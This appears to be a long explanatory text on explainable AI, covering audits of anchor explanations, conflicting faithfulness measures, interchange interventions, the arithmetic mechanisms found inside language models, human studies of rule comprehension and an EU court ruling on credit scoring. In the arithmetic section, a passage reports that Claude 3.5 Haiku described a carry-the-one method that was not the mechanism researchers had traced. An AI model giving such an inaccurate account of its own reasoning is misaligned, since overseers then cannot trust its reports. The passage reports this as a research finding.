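The people who most want to check an explanation often can't query the model. Rejected job applicants, for instance, could only pool the decisions and explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much an auditor can learn from such a collection.

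In their set-up, the auditor gets n random cases, each with the model's prediction and a local explanation. The local loss of an explanation is the share of the cases it covers that it assigns to the wrong class. For an anchor, this is one minus its precision. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ and tries to estimate the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of γ or more. With γ at 0.05, this is roughly the share whose anchor misses the 95 per cent precision target.

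The auditor can test an anchor only on other people who satisfy it, so coverage decides how much data the audit needs. If λ is the smallest coverage of any explanation, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the necessary number of cases grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer cases, every auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and some set of explanations. They also describe a method that succeeds with about

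1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the tolerance and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share. The method splits the cases in two and uses one half to test the explanations in the other.

The anchors for the neural network's rearrest predictions covered 1.1 per cent of cases on average. Confirming an anchor at 95 per cent confidence takes at least 59 covered cases, so an auditor would need about 5,400 people to check a typical one. The Anchors algorithm doesn't have this problem, because it can create as many covered inputs as the check requires.

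Coverage can become far smaller as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of a ball-shaped region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion.

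This example concerns linear explanations, but rules also cover fewer cases as conditions are added. If each condition holds for half of all people, independently of the others, a rule with nine conditions covers one person in 512. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect auditors to be able to check anchors for tabular data with few features, but not anchors for images, which mostly cover unrealistic composite images.

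The bound may be too pessimistic when only a few explanations are narrow, because λ is the smallest coverage of any explanation. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how many people can have narrow explanations. Let α be the size of the largest group in which no member's anchor covers another member. Then at most a fraction 2λα of people can have anchors with a coverage of λ or less. If α is 100, for example, no more than 2 per cent of people can have anchors that cover one person in 10,000 or fewer, and an auditor could leave them out and still check the rest. If the anchors form very many tiny, separate regions, α is large and the limit is useless. Bressan and colleagues regard their work as further support for the negative result in such cases.

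Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, which would help by letting the auditor test any input. But Bressan and colleagues show that estimating the average prediction in each region can still be hard for someone who knows the model completely, because the average also depends on how common each input is. The difficulty disappears if no anchor has exceptions, since a rule that always holds has a precision of 1 in every population.

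Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the explanations are candid, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a successful audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust. A lender that wants to hide that it considers income could give the explanation "D and H" to every applicant who has all three features. The rule has no exceptions, so no comparison with the model's decisions would contradict it.

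### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Measures of faithfulness for other kinds of explanation often contradict each other. *DocXEval* (2026) used several measures to rank explanation methods for models that read documents. One measure had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, but two had no correlation with any of the rest. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures to explanations that language models wrote in ordinary sentences. On a set of common-sense questions, the measures disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 48 per cent of cases on average, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses.

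Imprecise measurement could cause some of this disagreement, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures often test different claims. One common measure keeps only the features that an explanation mentions and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It too is called "sufficiency", although it compares the input with a single stripped-down version instead of with every case that satisfies the explanation. Another measure, comprehensiveness, removes the mentioned features and checks whether the prediction changes. A third, infidelity, checks whether numerical weights correctly predict changes in the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model, an input and three explanations for which each measure ranks a different explanation first.

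Suppose, for example, that a lender approves anyone who has a stable income and low debt, and also anyone who has a guarantor and a house. An applicant has all four. The explanation "income and debt" passes the first test, because these two features are enough for approval. It fails the second, because without them she would still qualify through her guarantor and house. The explanation "income and guarantor" fails the first test, because those two features alone are not enough, but passes the second, because without them she would be rejected. In the previous section's terms, "income and debt" is a sufficient reason and "income and guarantor" is a contrastive explanation. Each correctly answers a different question, so it makes little sense to ask which is more faithful.

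Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" has no complete meaning until someone specifies what an explanation means, which inputs to test it on and how to combine the results. They study feature weights and lists of important features, which can usually be interpreted in more than one way. A rule is clearer, because "if income and debt, approve" means that the two features are enough for approval. Precision is therefore a natural measure for rules, but we still have to choose which inputs to test and how many exceptions to accept. For the rule "if D, approve", precision was either 0.5 or 1, depending only on the choice of inputs.

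## Whether a rule can describe how the model computes its answer

A rule without exceptions always predicts the black box's answer, but it may still misdescribe the steps that produced the answer. Comparing more outputs cannot show whether it does. Someone with access to the model's internals can learn more about those steps by changing a value partway through the computation and seeing what happens to the output.

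### Three programs for one loan decision

The loan model approves anyone with at least two of stable income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (H). It could be running any of three programs. The counter totals the features in order. The tree tests H only if exactly one of I and D holds. The three-rule list starts with "if I and D, approve". We can distinguish these programs by changing their internal states. All three reject an applicant who has only a long history and an applicant who has only a stable income. We run each program on the income-only applicant, record its state after it has processed I and D, and copy that state into its run on the history-only applicant.

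| Program | State we copy | Before the swap | After the swap | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | total so far | 0 | 1 | approve, since 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Tree | next step | reject | test history | approve |
| Rule list | whether the first rule applies | no | no | reject |

The swap separates the rule list from the other two programs. It cannot separate the counter from the tree, because the totals 0, 1 and 2 correspond exactly to the tree's "reject", "test history" and "approve". A different change can, such as subtracting 1 from the counter's final total just before the program compares it with 2. An applicant with all three features then still gets approval, but an applicant with only I and D doesn't. The tree sends both applicants to the same leaf, so no change at that leaf could treat them differently.

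Trained networks raise the same problem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses images that contain a pointer and two digits. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the network is trained to classify whether the selected digit is large. Accuracy on new images of the same kind did not reveal what information a network was using. The intended account of the task mispredicted the effects of 52 per cent of small changes to the networks' internal values. The paper also proves that any account chosen from outputs alone will mispredict the effects of at least 36 per cent of these changes for some network that fits all the observations, however many are collected.

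### Conditions that the model may not represent

Rules for text usually refer to words, and rules for images refer to image segments. These units come from the explanation method, and the model may work with different ones. A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers and combines these lists in successive layers. An image network starts from pixels, and a separate program usually draws the segments. The rule "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, predict positive" could therefore match a network's predictions even if no part of the network checks for either word.

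Researchers find recognisable concepts inside networks, but rarely one per neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Parasite Features* that most researchers consider it too strong to assume that each neuron represents one concept. Many instead look for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' values. Anyone who claims that a rule describes a network's computation must therefore also say where in the network the rule's conditions are represented.

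### Accuracy about the reasoning process

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an interpretation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the reasoning process behind a prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations may produce very plausible text that has no connection to the model's calculations.

Plausible explanations can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more often when it was right, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's opinions of an explanation nor their performance with it is evidence of faithfulness.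 People who could judge faithfulness by reading an explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one.

This rules out the easiest tests, and the remaining ones rest on doubtful assumptions. Much of the research assumes that models with the same predictions always compute them in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that correctly described the counter as counting and the tree as following a path would count as unfaithful.

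The loan tree also violates the common assumption that a model that makes similar decisions about similar inputs reaches them in similar ways. It approves an applicant with all three features after two tests, but if she loses her stable income, it approves her after three tests and for a different pair of features. Accurate explanations of the two approvals have to differ because the tree follows a different path for each.

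Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An interpretation simplifies the model's reasoning, so critics can always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg expect little progress from more such counterexamples. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Local rules seem to suit the second approach, because a rule's conditions already define a region. But a rule may predict every output in its region and still misdescribe the steps the model takes, as "if I and D, approve" does for the counter.

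### Must every explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Rudin adds that if an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them.

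This is a good argument against a surrogate that predicts every input, but not against a rule that is exact within its own region. "If I and D, approve" is correct for both applicants it covers and doesn't apply to the other six, so it is never wrong but can't replace the model. The rules that a solver proves for boosted trees are exact in the same way. A reader also knows when such a rule applies, which resolves the worry about the unidentified tenth. That worry remains for anchors, because a reader can't tell which of the covered inputs are exceptions.

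Rudin separately objects that an explanation can match a model's predictions without following its calculations. This objection applies even to exact explanations. The three-rule list, for example, gives the same output as the counter for every input but computes it differently.

Rudin suggests calling these "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. Those names would be better for most local rules, but they slightly understate the scope of a proved rule, which also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

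### Explanations as idealisations

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends post-hoc explanations against the charge that they are mere rationalisations. As he sets it out, the charge is that the explanation computes a different function from the black box and sometimes makes different predictions, so it probably doesn't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. Molecules in real gases do interact, but the law is accurate enough in many conditions, and students who learn it understand something about gases. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term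 benefit of sharing.

According to Fleisher, a good idealisation makes a model simple enough to understand, marks some factors as unimportant and draws attention to one pattern among many. He argues that LIME does all three. Rules do too, and they have an advantage over LIME because their conditions specify where they apply. With other idealisations, such as the ideal gas law, users have to learn the limits separately.

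A rule helps us understand the model's behaviour. Fleisher adopts an account on which explanations give information about causal patterns, meaning how changing one thing affects another. "If I and D, approve" does this, because as long as both features stay the same, no change to credit history affects the decision. This pattern holds for all three loan programs, and the rule is useful to an applicant who wants to keep her approval. It could mislead an investigator who wants to know whether the lender considers credit history, because the counter adds credit history to every total.

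Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also replies to Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, but asks what separates an acceptable distortion from a deceptive one. One example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The Dutch health institute later dropped this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be the problem. The assumption about roads was a problem because it distorted the answer to an important question, who had caused the pollution. By the same standard, a rule can leave out credit history when it answers the applicant's question, but not when it answers the investigator's.

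Fleisher claims only that post-hoc explanation isn't misguided in principle. He concedes that methods such as LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter, that some are easy to manipulate, and that successful uses may still be rare.

### How language models do arithmetic

Researchers have found many rules at work inside language models, though not the ones children learn at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The details below are mostly for Llama 3 8B, which is small and old by current standards.

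Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of the network that compute the answer. They ran the model on a prompt and replaced one component's output with the output it produces for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the correct answer became much less likely, the component mattered. The components that matter are together called a circuit. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit still accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on these prompts. In the middle and later layers, the circuit needed about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent.

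Most of these neurons follow simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Other patterns depend on only one of the numbers in the problem, such as whether the first number is even. The model answers 158 because many neurons each contribute a little to that answer. A program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

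To test whether the heuristics contribute to the model's answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons that follow a given heuristic. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other prompts. The model still got many of these sums right because several unrelated heuristics support each answer. In Pythia, another of the four models, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched the prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero.

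Each heuristic is an if-then rule, and the evidence for it comes from the computation itself. But no single rule decides the answer, so quoting one would explain little, as with Boomer's voting rules. The 91 per cent figure is also generous, because a neuron counted as a match if its prompts overlapped with the heuristic's by more than 60 per cent, and because people had chosen the heuristics by looking at patterns they could recognise. Nikankin and colleagues add that their models read a multi-digit number as one token, and that a model that reads each digit separately may work differently.

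In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a related mixture in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two pathways at once. One estimates the sum, roughly by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The component for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model predicts the year in certain journal citations. When the researchers replaced it with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

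The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. Its response described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This method gives the right answer for any such sum, so comparing outputs would provide no evidence against it, but it isn't the method the researchers had traced. They point out that a model learns to do sums and to explain them by different processes, and that it learns the explanations by imitating those in its training text.

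### Rules inside attention heads

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They studied its attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text. At each position t, a head computes

output = sum over positions i ≤ t of (attention to i) × (information from i)

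The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features, each of which responds to particular kinds of text. They then looked for pairs of input features that switch an output feature on or off, and found three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule switches a feature on when one word follows another, with any text in between. One feature responds to "then" after an earlier "If".
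- An absence rule switches a feature off. One feature normally responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. If the word "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" occurs several times.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in higher layers. Absence rules applied to more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. To test them, the researchers put the blocking word at the start of texts that normally activate a feature. This reduced the feature's activation, and adding more copies of the word reduced it further.

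Absence rules resemble the hidden negations in a rule list. Someone who reads "if '://' and later 'com', switch on" would expect it to hold for every web address. They wouldn't find the exception by looking at texts that activate the feature, because those texts usually lack the blocking word. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that fit a skip-gram rule also contained something that could block it.

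These rules come from the model's own calculations, so the case for calling them computationally faithful is much stronger than it is for an anchor. However, they only describe when an internal feature switches on, not why the model chooses its next word, and 100 rules for one feature of one attention head is a lot to read. The accuracy test was also lenient because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it, and so included few near misses that would have exposed an overly broad rule. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

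### Testing a proposed rule by swapping internal states

The swap between two loan applicants is an example of an interchange intervention, which researchers use to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. If the network responds to such swaps in the same way as the algorithm, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. Sutter and colleagues describe the test formally. Suppose the algorithm first computes an intermediate value v = f(x) from the input x, and then computes the output y = g(x, v). For a base input b and a source input s, the algorithm's output after the swap is

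y = g(b, f(s))

Researchers pick the part of the network that is supposed to hold v, copy its contents from the run on s into the run on b, and check whether the network also returns y. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which it does, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

If a network makes the loan decisions by counting, v could be I + D, and g approves if v + H is at least 2. Let b be the applicant who has only a long history and s the one who has only a stable income. The counting hypothesis then predicts approval after the swap, while the hypothesis that the network tries the three rules in turn predicts rejection.

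The hard part is finding v in the network. Distributed Alignment Search starts from a proposed algorithm and uses training to find directions along which swapping values has the effects the algorithm predicts.

Interchange interventions can also help build better explanations. *CAuSE* (2025) describes training a surrogate on them as well as on the black box's outputs, so that changes to the surrogate's internal states have the same effects as the corresponding changes in the black box. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the region of inputs where a proposed account passes the test and study how those inputs differ from the ones where it fails. The differences can reveal a distinction or an intermediate step that the account left out. Repeating the procedure on a toy logic task recovered an account from scratch. The method is close to the graded faithfulness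 that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, since it identifies where a description of the model's steps holds, much as a rule's conditions identify where a prediction holds.

### Several accounts can pass the same test

Passing a causal test may mean very little if the proposed account is too simple to fail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines circuits in a way that gives every model a trivial one, in which a single variable computes the whole output and any others are constant. For the loan model, this would be like the account "work out the decision, then report it", which passes every swap without explaining how the model reaches the decision.

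Méloux, Portet and colleagues show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that more detailed accounts can also be ambiguous. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute this, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively.

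They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found 85 such circuits and, on average, 536 consistent ways to interpret each one as a series of logical steps. Next they started from the algorithms. They tested two of the 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement. Both could be matched to the network with a perfect score for interchange interventions, in a total of 159 ways.

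Larger networks were more ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. In the second search, fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one perfect match.

Some of these numbers make the problem look worse than it is for someone who only wants to know which rule a model follows, because two matches count as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are more troubling. They may be partly due to the task having only four possible inputs (apart from some random noise), which leaves few swaps that could separate the algorithms. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, although the improvement stopped at about four tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s was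 still ambiguous, with 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

The counter and the tree show how this can happen. Both pass every possible swap of the state they reach after income and debt, and only a different kind of intervention told them apart. More varied interventions should therefore remove some of the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to cover all of a network's internal states, with a reason given for any omission. They also consider accepting several accounts, as long as each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics in which the underlying entities differ but the predictions are the same.

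The test can also find a mechanism that doesn't exist, which is more worrying. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Suppose a language model stores two numbers when it reads the subject of a sentence. The first, g, is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the model never uses it. The second, v, determines the verb, which is "is" if v is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both "the man next to the counter" (g = −1) and "the woman next to the counter" (g = +1) have v = −0.5, so the model correctly continues both with "is".

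Suppose a search for directions treats the sum g + v as a single feature. Copying this feature from the woman's sentence into the man's raises the sum from −1.5 to 0.5. The swap divides the increase of 2 equally between g and v, so v rises to 0.5 and the model continues with "are". The swap itself created the connection that makes the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is plural.

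Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in real language models on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They allowed only linear combinations of neurons, which researchers had considered fairly safe. Earlier work had shown that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the combinations are unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues conclude that an account must pass the causal test to be faithful, but that passing doesn't prove it is.

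One way to find out which tests to trust is to try them on systems people already understand. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) does this with simulated systems and deliberately broken explanations. One causal measure, CAE, distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones in every type of system. However, the researchers specified by hand which parts of each system corresponded to which parts of the explanation. The result therefore doesn't show that CAE would detect a parasite feature, which arises when a program searches for the correspondence.

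We may also be able to make reliable predictions without identifying a single correct account. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* starts with 64 candidate accounts of the pointer task and uses interventions to eliminate those that make wrong predictions. The paper proves that the remaining candidates all correctly predict the network's output for a whole class of interventions, so we can use any of them for that class. The guarantee holds only if the account the network actually follows is one of the 64.

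## What people learn from rules and what the law requires of an explanation

Most people who receive a rule about a model can't look inside the model to check the rule, so they can only draw conclusions from the rule itself. Researchers have studied what people learn from rules by asking them to apply rules, predict a model's decisions and choose the explanation they find more convincing. People can apply a rule well but predict the model's decisions badly, and they can find a false rule convincing.

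### Tables, trees, lists and sets

People assumed for decades that smaller models are easier to read. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) was among the first studies to test this, comparing decision tables, trees and rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) summarises the finding that people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence when models were larger. The relationship was weaker in parts of the study, and the participants may have known little about the subject of the data.

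Knowledge of the subject seems to affect whether people find larger or smaller models easier to understand. In another experiment that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, 100 students compared models learned from two data sets. They found larger models easier to understand for labour data, a subject the researchers expected them to know, and smaller models easier for data about contact lenses.

The order of the rules can matter more than their number. Forty-seven students in a data mining course at Stanford saw either a rule set or a Bayesian rule list, the type of model from the stroke study. Both models predicted which of six diseases a patient had. The students described in their own words which patients the model would diagnose with a given disease, and answered true-or-false questions about whether a few facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis.

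| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

A common mistake with the list was to forget that a rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. The implicit negations in a rule list therefore mislead even readers who have studied logic and data analysis.

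The comparison isn't purely between sets and lists, though. The researchers had designed their own method to produce short rules with little overlap, and the list had no rule for two of the six diseases. A rule set full of conflicts, like many of those from Orange, might have done much worse.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured which kinds of complexity make a rule set slow to use. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of invented aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out what the rules recommended, checked a suggested recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact would alter a recommendation's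 correctness.

New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, slowed people the most. Each one added about six seconds to an answer, while each additional rule added about one second. Repeating a condition in several rules had no clear effect. To the researchers' surprise, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full than when they used a name defined elsewhere. Explanation methods that replace raw features with named concepts may therefore slow readers down, although familiar concepts could be easier than invented ones.

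None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. In the experiments on model size, however, accuracy depended on the type of question. Participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to apply the rules, and their odds of answering correctly were roughly 80 per cent lower. A rejected loan applicant who wonders whether paying off a debt would help is asking this harder kind of question.

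### Why longer rules can seem more plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish a comprehensible model, which people can apply with few mistakes, from a plausible one, which people are likely to accept. They tested plausibility in five online experiments with 390 participants and nearly 3,000 judgments. The first experiment used 158 pairs of rules. The two rules in each pair were about equally accurate and general, but one was shorter. In one pair, both rules classified a mushroom as edible. The shorter rule required only a smell of anise, while the longer one had four conditions, on the gills, stalk, ring and spores.

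People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects. They preferred longer ones for mushrooms and for the quality of life in cities, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.20 between length and preference (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For traffic accidents and films, the correlations were close to zero. The mushroom result is weaker than it looks because it comes from only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treated all 250 judgments as independent.

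One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. They judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail made the description more like Linda and therefore more believable.

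Some people may also misread "and", since an invitation to "friends and colleagues" doesn't require guests to be both. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with an entry test that checked whether participants understood "and" in the logical sense. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. But the share of participants who failed the entry test rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Those who remained may have been more careful in general, so misreading "and" may not explain the whole change.

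Longer rules can also be more informative. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to recognise an elephant, but it leaves out the animal's size, tusks and grey skin. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention an earlier study in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short.

This is awkward for methods that remove every unnecessary condition. The loan model approves anyone with at least two of stable income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (H). Adding H to "if I and D, approve" only makes the rule apply to fewer applicants, but a reader may find the longer rule more convincing because it more closely describes an ideal customer.

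In another experiment, people saw how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They tended to prefer the more precise rule, with a correlation of 0.24, but the number of films made no clear difference. In one pair, the first rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52 per cent) and the second about 29 of 55 (53 per cent). A one-point difference means nothing when one rule covers only 55 films, and the first rule rests on far more evidence. Readers of anchors may make the same mistake if they look at precision and ignore coverage.

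### Predicting a model with anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations and tried to predict the model's decisions on ten new cases. They then saw one explanation and predicted ten more, and did the same after a second explanation. Each student used LIME for one data set and anchors for the other. A similar test used a model that answers questions about pictures. It had a single round of explanations and 20 questions per picture.

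Students could answer "I don't know" and were supposed to make a prediction only if they were very confident. Precision in the table is the share of their predictions that were correct. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Precision with LIME | Precision with anchors | Cases answered with LIME | Cases answered with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
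| Income, two explanations | 89.9 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.1 | 45.4 |
| First picture | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Second picture | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

Anchors led to much higher precision in four of the six comparisons, and LIME was slightly ahead in the other two. Students were faster with anchors in every comparison. After one explanation on the income data, for instance, they needed 13 seconds per prediction with an anchor and 28.5 with LIME.

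Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives an estimate of the share of all cases that students got right. On the income data, that is about 61 per cent after one LIME explanation and 43 per cent after one anchor. Students with LIME did better by this measure in all six comparisons. Before any explanation, students had got about 44 per cent of the income cases right and 36 per cent wrong. After one anchor, they got almost the same share right and none wrong. Students learned from the anchor when not to guess, which is valuable if wrong predictions are harmful, but it didn't help them predict more of the model's decisions.

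### A stricter test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the option to abstain because it favours explanations that apply to very few cases. They made three other changes. Participants never had to predict a case whose explanation they had seen, since an explanation often reveals the answer. Half the test cases were ones the model got wrong, so guessing the true answer didn't help. Participants studied the same examples first without explanations and then with them, to isolate what the explanations added.

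Thirty-two undergraduates gave 2,166 answers about two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted income. In one kind of test, they predicted the model's output for new cases. In the other, they saw a case and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for an altered version.

With LIME, accuracy on the income data rose by 11.3 percentage points from an average of about 71 per cent. With anchors it rose by 5.0 points, give or take 8.6, so the true effect could be zero. On film reviews, the gains were 1.0 point for LIME and 1.7 for anchors, and neither was statistically significant. The LIME result on income data was the only significant one among ten such comparisons, and with a p-value of 0.014, it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

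Anchors can fail in the second kind of test because they describe what is enough to keep a prediction, and the test is about what would change it. In one example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed a few other words. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new prediction, which was negative. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

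The two studies are compatible. Anchors help people recognise the cases they can predict, and this benefit disappears when they have to predict every case. But both studies are small. Hase and Bansal divided 39 test sessions among ten combinations of method and data, and about four sessions for each is too few to reliably detect a modest benefit. Their results therefore don't show that anchors are useless.

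### Convincing without being faithful

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". These ratings didn't predict whether people went on to answer correctly. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. An explanation that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

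This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people's opinions of an explanation are not evidence of its faithfulness. The mushroom experiment involved no black box, so the participants' preferences could reflect only their ideas about mushrooms and their habits of reasoning. Similarly, a rule about a lender's model such as "If income is low and debt is high, reject" sounds right because lenders ought to care about income and debt. It would sound just as right if the model relied instead on postcodes that correlate with both.

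A faithful rule can also sound wrong. Lage and colleagues recall a model of pneumonia risk that associated asthma with a lower chance of death. Doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, so fewer of them died, and the model learned the pattern without the reason. A rule such as "if the patient has asthma, predict low risk" would sound absurd to a doctor, which would help expose a dangerous flaw. Developers who chose explanations for their plausibility might discard this one.

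Users can come to trust a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In research on medical decision support that Lage and colleagues cite, very detailed explanations increased users' trust but made them rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust. Since a decision often has several correct explanations, an organisation can choose the ones that make its model look acceptable.

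### The European Union's Court of Justice

A legal duty to explain a decision could protect people from convincing but inaccurate explanations, but only if the duty covers accuracy. The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to such a decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

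Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the information she received, including her score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. Yet the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation therefore failed even the basic test of behavioural faithfulness, because it suggested the opposite of the actual result.

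In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in Case C-203/22 that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The person assessed must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her only the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

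Commentators stress different parts of the ruling. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads it as requiring detailed information on "the data and formulas". CDBF's banking law commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* concludes that the company must explain the algorithm but need not disclose it. The second reading fits the press release better, because the Court's stated concern is whether the person can understand the explanation, and a formula may not help with that.

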